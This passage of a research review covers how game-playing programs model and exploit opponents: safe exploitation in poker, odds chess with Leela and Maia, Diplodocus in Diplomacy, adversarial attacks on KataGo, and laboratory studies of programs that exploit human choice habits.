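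Restricted responses take a lot of computation in large games because each new model requires solving the whole game again. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) instead solves the game piece by piece during play, much as Libratus and Pluribus did. The paper's approximate best response, which was given Slumbot's strategy, won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/game against Slumbot at full-size no-limit hold'em. Local best response won 1,388 ± 150 mbb/game against the same version. GTO Wizard AI won 194 mbb/game against Slumbot in 2022 with near-equilibrium play, although possibly against a different version.

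Milec and colleagues tested the restricted form of their method on smaller games. At w = 1/2, its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain, far below the theoretical limit. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes how to extend restricted responses to games with more than two players, by giving each opponent a separate probability of playing as modelled.

### How much data a model needs

All of these responses depend on the quality of the model. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested what happens when the model is built from fewer hands. Their opponent resembled Orange, an overly aggressive program from an earlier match between computers and people. Even a perfect response within the smaller game could win only 28 millibets a hand from it.

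With a million recorded hands, raising w increased winnings against the model but eventually reduced them against the real opponent, because the response had begun to exploit chance patterns in the data. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising w made the response both riskier and less profitable, and equilibrium play was the better choice.

The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. A million hands of the program playing itself showed its normal play but were useless for building a restricted response. They left out situations the program usually avoided, and in those situations the model of the program defaulted to always calling. The best response was then built to exploit a habit the program did not have.

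Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data biased response, sets w separately for each situation. In one version, w rises from zero to its maximum over the first ten observations of a situation. With no observations, the program assumes a worst-case opponent and plays for equilibrium. This version gained very little from 100 or 1,000 hands, but it took on little extra risk and could learn from hands of self-play.

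A match against people supplies much less information. Each of Libratus's four opponents played about 30,000 hands, in a game much larger than limit hold'em. Players normally see an opponent's cards only at a showdown, so folded hands stay hidden. A program can try unusual actions to draw out more information, but these cost money. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same limit on worst-case expected loss to these actions as to the rest of the program's play. A person who makes large mistakes in common situations would be easier to model than Orange, because a program would need fewer hands to detect them.

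### Staking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response still puts some of the equilibrium player's guarantee at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that all exploitation carries this risk, but they disproved it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) by showing that a player can keep the guarantee by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. Brown and Sandholm exempted this conservative approach from their objection to exploiting opponents.

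Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain when this is possible. The opponent's strategy must be a "gift", meaning that there is an equilibrium strategy against which it is not a best response. Against that equilibrium strategy, the opponent earns less than they could. The exploiter keeps a running allowance, k, which starts at zero and changes after each round:

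new k = old k + u(x, y) − v

Here x is the strategy the exploiter just used. Since the opponent's full strategy is unknown, y is the strategy most damaging to the exploiter that is consistent with the cards and actions it saw. In the simplest version, the exploiter plays a best response to its model of the opponent if that response's exploitability is at most k, and an equilibrium strategy otherwise. The exploiter's expected total therefore never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees.

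In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, safe exploitation is impossible. Every strategy breaks even against equal probabilities, so the biased opponent gives nothing away and k stays at zero. If the game also has the fourth move that loses to the other three, the exploiter wins a point the first time the opponent uses it. This raises k to 1, which is enough to risk playing paper for one round. If the opponent plays rock in that round, k rises to 2 and the exploiter can continue. If the opponent plays scissors, k returns to 0 and the exploiter goes back to equal probabilities until the opponent uses the fourth move again. Always playing paper wins on average against this opponent, so k tends to grow, and the exploiter eventually plays paper nearly all the time.

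In poker, an expected-value mistake counts as a gift to the opponent, but a frequency mistake alone does not. A safe exploiter can risk what it has gained from expected-value mistakes to exploit frequency mistakes. If its opponent makes only frequency mistakes, the exploiter has no gains to risk and cannot begin exploiting them.

This accounting protects against an opponent who feigns weakness. A poker player could fold to every bet in small pots until a program starts to bluff more often, and then call its bluffs in large ones. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) says that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to this kind of deception. Against a safe exploiter, the opponent loses at least as much, on average, by feigning weakness as they can win back afterwards.

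Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is not available for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the program's own near-equilibrium strategy, so exploiting an opponent never makes the program's worst case worse. This guarantee is very weak for programs as exploitable as the no-limit ones that Lisý and Bowling tested, which could lose far more than they would by folding every hand.

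### Exploiting programs in 2026

Three papers from 2026 describe programs that learn about an opponent during play. All three use Leduc hold'em, which is played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card and shares one public card, with two rounds of betting. The game is small enough for researchers to compute exact best responses.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained *AlphaExploitem*, a neural network that takes as input every earlier hand against the current opponent. It learned by playing copies and past versions of itself, as well as simple scripted opponents such as a "maniac" that almost always raises and a "folder" that almost always folds. They tested it in Leduc poker and in three-card Kuhn poker, against both the training opponents and new ones.

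Comparing the program's results with those reported for equilibrium play and exact best responses shows how much it captured of the added gain available from modelling its opponent. The figures below are averages in big blinds per hand.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 8 training opponents | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, 12 new opponents | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
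| Kuhn, 7 training opponents | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, 7 new opponents | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, AlphaExploitem captured about 62% of the added gain against the training opponents and 45% against the new ones. In Kuhn poker, it captured about nine-tenths against the training opponents and little more than a third against the new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the network, its Leduc winnings fell to 0.54 against the training opponents and 0.52 against the new ones, so about half of its profit came from what it had learned about the opponent. It still lost slightly to an equilibrium strategy.

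The hand-written opponents made very large mistakes. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) used opponents with subtler mistakes, created by shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy wherever it mixed between actions. Its network learned first to predict opponents' actions and then to exploit them. Against 12 new opponents, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play did.

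Much of that average comes from one hyper-aggressive opponent, from whom StratFormer gained an extra 0.821. Its average gain against the other 11 was 0.04, slightly less than the 0.05 it gave up against an equilibrium player. It did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12, and worst against one who called a little too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against opponents who rarely folded.

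Neither network guarantees a limit on its losses to an opponent who exploits it. Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, does. The program tracks how often the opponent takes each action in broad types of situation. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when statistical evidence indicates that it exceeds a set margin, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. From this it computes a restricted response and that response's exact exploitability. If the exploitability is above a fixed budget, the program discards the response and tries a smaller w. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but cannot make its expected loss exceed the budget. Unlike Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploiter, the program may risk that budget even if the opponent has lost nothing through mistakes.

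In a test of the method, the program played Leduc against 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two isolated blunders, and half had slight biases throughout their play. The budget was 0.15 chips a hand. By the last fifth of an 800-hand match, the program was gaining an average of 0.209 chips a hand over equilibrium play, compared with 1.169 for a perfect best response. It profited from 13 of the 24 opponents.

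A simpler program with the same model played a best response half the time and equilibrium the other half. It gained slightly more, at 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04 chips a hand, almost 14 times the budget. Simple mixing had the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors, on a smaller scale.

Li and Huang also tested the program against an opponent that feigned weakness. The opponent first played with a strong bias, then switched to the best response to the program's strategy once the program had begun to exploit that bias. Over the match, the program lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand without the budget and 0.009 with it.

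The main limit on the program's gains was the number of hands it needed. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% required around 1,000 observations, and an 800-hand match provided only tens of observations for each type of situation. Of the 12 opponents with slight biases throughout their play, the program began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a slightly larger version of Leduc, three opponents made isolated blunders from which a best response could have won 1.30 to 1.39 chips a hand. The program gained nothing from these blunders in 800 hands because the situations came up too rarely.

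It is hard to know how these results would carry over to people. Leduc has only a few hundred decision points, depending on how one counts them. The opponents were also programs, and nearly all kept the same strategy throughout a match. Researchers based many of them on recognisable human styles but chose how large their mistakes would be, which largely determines how much an exploiter can win. Caen and colleagues list tests against people as future work. Johanson and colleagues used full-size limit hold'em, and Milec and colleagues used full-size no-limit, but their opponents were programs too.

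### Rock-paper-scissors tournaments

Tournaments reward exploitation more than single matches against strong opponents do. In repeated rock-paper-scissors contests, every program plays a long match against every other, including some weak programs that organisers enter on purpose. A program that plays at random only breaks even against the weakest entrants, while programs that model their opponents beat these entrants round after round. This explains the random player's low rank in McCracken and Bowling's tournaments.

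Iocaine Powder, a program by Dan Egnor, won the first international rock-paper-scissors programming contest in 1999. It predicted the opponent's next move from patterns in the match so far, then considered several levels of outguessing. It could beat the predicted move, or beat the reply of an opponent who had foreseen that, and so on around the cycle. It used whichever level would have scored best up to that point, so it did not have to decide in advance how far the opponent reasoned.

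The computer poker competition had a similar event, which ranked programs by their total winnings. Johanson and Bowling report that in the two years before their paper, the winners of this event had lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest to finish first. Many of the top programs did this without modelling each opponent during play; their designers had instead guessed in advance at a weakness that many entrants would share.

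## Chess at odds, Diplomacy and Go

Strong programs beat people at chess and Go without modelling them, as long as the game starts level. The same approach works badly in chess if the program starts without a piece, and in Diplomacy, where seven players depend on one another's help. In both cases, programs did much better once their designers made them predict how people play. The reverse has happened in Go, where weak players have beaten a superhuman program because they knew one of its flaws.

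### Chess from a lost position

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. A side that starts a queen down will lose against perfect play. The value of the game for that side is then a loss, and since no strategy can do worse, each of its strategies has an exploitability of zero. Equilibrium reasoning gives a chess engine playing that side no basis for choosing between moves, and trying to exploit the opponent can't worsen the engine's guaranteed result.

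Suppose the engine has two moves in a lost position. One is a quiet exchange of pieces, after which the opponent wins 95% of the time and loses the rest. The other sets a trap with only one winning reply, which the opponent finds 60% of the time and otherwise loses. An engine designed to assume perfect replies scores both moves as losses. With an accurate model of the opponent, it calculates that the exchange yields 0.05 points on average and the trap 0.4. In a level position, where a sound move would secure a draw worth half a point, the same trap would be a mistake.

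*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving odds. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, a strong club player is rated about 2,000 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500. A player rated 150 points above an opponent should score about 70%.

This changed with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's self-play system AlphaZero. Its neural network estimates the likely result from a position and gives each legal move a probability. A search then follows the most promising continuations, returning most often to the moves that have turned out best for the side making them. The longer the search runs, the closer to perfect it assumes the opponent's replies will be.

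Leela's volunteer developers changed both the network and the search. They trained networks on games in which Leela starts a piece down against an engine that imitates people. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the developers first used about 100,000 games and now use more than 400,000. The two sides never swap colours, so the network learns to give odds with one colour and to play like a person with the other. Leela's search can then look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

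Joshi's change to the search keeps the modelled opponent fallible. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops updating how often it expects each reply. These frequencies come from a shallow search, so they still include plausible mistakes. The program keeps searching its own moves as deeply as time allows. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

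| Positions searched per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with a fallible opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela won less often when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800, because the extra calculation led it to reject traps that the opponent would have fallen into. With the new method, more calculation kept helping. Joshi reports that the method added about 150 rating points to Leela's results against people online.

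### Leela against titled players

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial online match at knight odds, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2. In three earlier matches against grandmasters at the same odds, the engine Komodo Dragon had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test at rook odds. The players met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and competed for prize money. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed. The article also gives Leela's online blitz results at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50.

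| Odds | Time for each human player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters | 39, 11, 9 |

In Jerusalem, Leela won 9, drew 5 and lost 3 of its 17 rook-odds games against titled players. Everyone who beat it at rook odds played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by the engine Stockfish, and some players lost with accuracy above 90%.

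People did much better against Leela when they had more time to think. At rook odds, Leela's results correspond to a rating of 2,909 in blitz and 2,321 in long games. Part of that gap arises because everyone plays worse at speed, but the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the usual difference is about 500 points, compared with nearly 600 here. It also estimates that in long games a player rated about 2,400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds.

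Practice helped people too. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers gave the players an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded. He had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead by 20 points to 14. He credited the many very fast games he had played against Leela at full queen odds.

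Leela models a typical strong opponent rather than the person at the board, so it drops points against weaker players. It assumes the opponent is good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly it often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, although Leela would probably have beaten many of them by playing on.

### Predicting human moves with Maia

An engine learning to play at odds needs to train against opponents that make realistic human mistakes. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* identifies the human-like opponents in Leela's training as versions of Maia, a family of networks that predict the move a person will play rather than the best move.

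The first Maia, released in 2020, used a separate network for each band of player ratings. The latest version, Maia-3, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) trained it on blitz games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that every skill level counted equally. The network also receives the current position and the seven before it, and gives a probability for each possible move. The earlier positions improve its predictions, perhaps because they reveal a player's plans.

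Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from other Lichess games. They left out the first ten moves, which a network can memorise, and moves by players short of time. Maia-3's first choice matched the person's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best.

No model could predict close to 100% of a player's moves because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position. But an engine can exploit an opponent without predicting their exact move. To judge the trap in the earlier example, it needs the probability that the opponent will miss the winning reply (about 40%), but not which wrong move they will play instead. Match rates are a poor measure of how accurate such probabilities are.

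Modelling an individual player takes more data. *Matilda* (2026) summarises earlier work in which retraining Maia on one player's games raised its match rate by four or five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games by that player. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better. A newer method starts from players with similar habits and can make individual predictions from about 20 games.

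### Diplomacy and incompatible conventions

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, the players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. A player usually needs help to take territory. One unit can support another unit's move, including a rival's, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

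In Diplomacy, a player who controls 18 supply centres wins. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would each average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, so one network proposes a short list and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed options, tries small changes to the best ones, and adds any change that does better. Both networks then train on the results.

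In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human specialists, who could practise against it beforehand. It averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Its strategy was still far from an equilibrium, since a program trained to beat it won about 90% of their games.

With seven players, the same method failed to produce an agent that played well among human-like players. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of an agent against six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from records of human games.

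| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Agent initialised from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent initialised from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share against SearchBots, although a lone SearchBot among DORAs did far worse. Even two runs of the same training method produced agents that played badly together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settled near a different equilibrium. If everyone expects a certain unit to attack and its neighbour to support it, a player does best by following that convention, but a newcomer who expects the reverse will waste both orders. The three-player voting game described earlier has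 the same problem in a simpler form.

An agent that started from human games and then improved through similar training scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. It scored only 3.2% among DORAs, so general strength cannot explain the difference. The human games had taught it conventions that it shared with SearchBot but not with DORA.

Pluribus showed that having more than two players does not by itself make human data necessary. Poker is highly adversarial even with six players, and a player can win without anyone's help, whereas winning at Diplomacy almost always requires help from other players.

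### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept most of DORA's training method but tied it to human play. They first trained a network to imitate people, which gives a probability τ(a) for each action a. The new agent, Diplodocus, looks for a strategy π that maximises

(expected reward from π) − λ · D(π, τ)

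D measures how far π departs from the imitation network's prediction. It is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions that π would choose, so it is zero when the two agree and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the average reward of action a, the best strategy chooses a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

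If people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer action is worth 0.1 more in score, the strategy chooses the rarer action 23% of the time with λ at 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time with λ at 0.01. When λ is large, a small difference in value barely moves the strategy away from human habits, but a serious blunder becomes unlikely at either setting. This is realistic, because people tend to see and avoid the worst mistakes even where an imitation network would sometimes make them.

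When Diplodocus calculates its move, it models the players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some of whom stay close to human habits while others pursue reward more freely. It uses a very low λ for its own move, which is therefore close to its best reply to the human-like play it predicts from the others. On the first turn it uses a higher λ, which makes its openings more human-like.

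Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-High was tied more strongly to human play during training than Diplodocus-Low. For comparison, they also entered DORA and BRBot, an agent trained as an approximate best response to the imitation network. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. The ranks below cover the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and adjust for the strength of their opponents and their starting positions.

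| Agent | Average score over 50 games (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, a gap nearly three times its standard error. Since the two agents had similar training, the gap is a fair estimate of what human data added in this game. The tournament does not show whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people, whose scores are also uncertain.

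A larger test against a varied population of programs separated the two agents more clearly. The Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of one point. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had adapted too closely to the imitation network, including to blunders that real players seldom make. As with restricted Nash responses in poker, a strategy that relied only partly on its model did better.

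Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Diplodocus gained partly by exploiting people's mistakes and partly by making moves its human partners could understand, and its score does not show how much each contributed. Cicero, another Meta agent, applied human-regularised planning to the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language.

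### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far stronger than any person in ordinary games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary practises against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies, whereas a normal self-play program would use its own. It therefore starts with an unusually good model of its opponent, though not a perfect one, because the prediction leaves out KataGo's search.

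The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and Wang and colleagues blocked it with a simple rule about when to pass. They then trained another adversary, which exploited a deeper flaw by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

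This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help during play. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he won 14 of 15 games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

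The method also worked against other programs, especially when people used it. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it still predicted KataGo's replies. People who understood the method beat both programs and several others with it.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. One trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. The other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's architecture caused the weakness.

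| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

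All of these attacks used variants of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the program could beat every earlier adversary. One newly trained adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, the defended programs failed against new versions of the ring that a person would find no harder than the old ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that those copies don't create.

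Like the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, KataGo is strong but not close to equilibrium. Its opponents could also play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed, an advantage nobody has against a person. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might defend itself better by continuing to learn while an opponent searches for its flaws.

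## Laboratory games in which a program exploits people

A program that plays against people can learn from their moves during the game, or practise beforehand against a model fitted to other people's choices. Researchers have tried both, mostly in very simple games with students or online volunteers.

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors give the most direct measure of the added gain from modelling. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two sides, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Equilibrium play breaks even in both games, so whatever a program wins beyond luck comes from predicting its opponent. A program that correctly predicts a person's choice in matching pennies with probability p gains an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points a round. If it is right 60% of the time, it gains an average of 0.2 points a round.

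### Mind-reading machines

Engineers at Bell Labs built machines to play matching pennies against people in the 1950s. Hagelbarger's ran on telephone relays, and he described it in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). He saw it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which he thought would help telephone companies meet customers' changing needs.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, designed a simpler machine. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) describes how it worked. The machine secretly predicted whether the player would move a lever left or right, and scored a point if it was correct. Otherwise the player scored. It looked for patterns in the player's behaviour and remembered them. For instance, if a player usually switched sides after losing twice in a row, a machine of this kind could predict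 a switch the next time the player lost twice.

Choosing at random would protect a player from such a machine, but Satat's *Mind Reader* points out that people find it extremely hard to produce random sequences.

In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both machines in software. Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's, and a simple modern predictor beat both. The machines played each other, so the results don't show which would win more against people.

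### Rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds

The best-known human habit in rock-paper-scissors is win-stay, lose-shift: repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. A program can exploit this by playing paper after a person wins with rock. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025) reviews the evidence for this and other habits. In one experiment, the size of the reward affected people's tendency to repeat a winning move but not their tendency to switch after a loss. Some studies, but not others, also found that people play rock slightly too often. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2016) found that people overplayed rock even against a computer using the equilibrium strategy, which gave them no pattern to react to.

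Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, measured how much a program could win from such habits. Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds and earned money according to their results. The students knew they were playing an AI.

The program combined five simple predictors. The first used the person's last move, the second used the last two, and so on up to five. Each predicted the move the person had most often made after the same sequence. In every round, the program followed the predictor that would have scored best over the previous five rounds. A second version used ten predictors and looked back over ten rounds.

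The program beat more than 95% of the students. The version with five predictors won an average of 37 more rounds than it lost, a gain of about 0.12 a round over equilibrium play. Its most one-sided result was 198 wins, 55 ties and 47 losses. The students would have earned an average of 50 yuan if either side had played at random, and losing by 37 rounds reduced this to about 44.

A gain of this size takes many rounds to distinguish from luck. Two players who choose at random will often be 15 or 20 wins apart after 300 rounds. At 0.12 a round, the program's expected lead takes about 170 rounds to reach twice the standard deviation due to chance.

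The students' preference for rock explains only a small part of the result. In 300 rounds they played rock 107 times on average, paper 96 and scissors 97, so always playing paper would have produced a lead of about 10 rounds. The rest of the lead must have come from individual habits and from patterns in the order of moves.

Predictors with a medium-length memory worked best. In the games of the 11 students who faced the ten-predictor version, the predictor that used one past move would have finished 25 rounds ahead on average, compared with 48 for the one that used four moves and only 7 for the one that used nine. Wang and colleagues connect this with the limits of human short-term memory. A lack of data could also explain it. There are 81 possible sequences of four moves, so each comes up three or four times in 300 rounds, but there are 19,683 sequences of nine moves, so nearly every one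 that occurs is new.

People can escape a program that exploits a simple habit. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), 194 students each played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, without being told anything about their opponent. Each program tracked one kind of pattern. The simplest kept three running totals: how often the student repeated a move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move that loses to it. Others needed nine totals because they also used one fact about the previous round, such as who had won. The most complex needed 27 because they combined two facts, such as the student's last two moves.

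Students often noticed the simple programs' methods and used them to their own advantage, but they lost reliably to the complex programs. The more strongly people had shown a pattern in earlier games against each other, the more the programs won by exploiting it (a correlation of 0.96). People evidently keep many of these habits even when an opponent is using them to win. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, a 2025 study of later experiments by Brockbank and Vul, also reports that people readily exploit a program that always plays rock after paper, but struggle to detect more complex patterns in an opponent's moves.

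To exploit people, a program also has to respond strongly to the weaknesses it detects in their play. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002), people played two games against standard learning algorithms. The algorithms were more sensitive than people to exploitable play, but changed their own play too little to gain much from it.

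The rules of a game can matter more than the quality of the opponent model. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a game in which both players earn the same at equilibrium, but one player's largest payoff comes from the move they should make most often and the other's from the move they should make least often. When people played each other, only 15% of those in the second role finished ahead, because they strayed from equilibrium in pursuit of the large payoff.

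Griessinger and colleagues then had 76 students play 100 rounds against each of two programs, after telling them they faced an algorithm that would respond to their choices. One program used fictitious play, which predicts the student's next move from the frequencies of past moves. The other also estimated how its own moves would influence that move. Students in the favoured position earned less against the more sophisticated program, but those in the other position did equally badly against both. Overall, the students did about as well against the programs as other students had done against people.

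### Training an adversary on a model of human choice

A program that starts with no data spends much of a short game learning about its opponent. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had their program do most of this learning before the game.

The researchers first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent neural network, the learner model, to predict each choice from the choices and rewards before it. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, on the learner model, which stood in for a person and stayed fixed. The adversary earned a reward whenever the model's behaviour met the adversary's objective. The researchers then tested the adversary on new people, recruited online. In two of the three tasks, the learner model took in each person's choices and gave the adversary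 a running summary of what that person had learned so far.

| Task and aim of the adversary | People used to train the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares: make people prefer one | 484 | 157 | They chose it 70% of the time, against 50% for equal choice |
| Go/no-go: cause errors | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game: earn as much as possible | 232 | 209 | Higher earnings than with random repayments |
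| Trust game: equalise earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller earnings gap than with random repayments |

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if their choice carried a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares carried rewards. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not give its target square more rewards than the other.

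Simulations show how the adversary got around this rule. It first rewarded the target square until the learner model had settled on it, then placed rewards on the other square when the model was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to collect them. After that, an occasional reward was enough to maintain the preference. If the model began choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

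Much of this success depended on human data. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from its rewards. The model of human choice chose the target 58% of the time against that adversary and 76% of the time against the one trained on human data. The 18-percentage-point gap is an estimate of what modelling people added, although real people chose the target somewhat less often than the model did.

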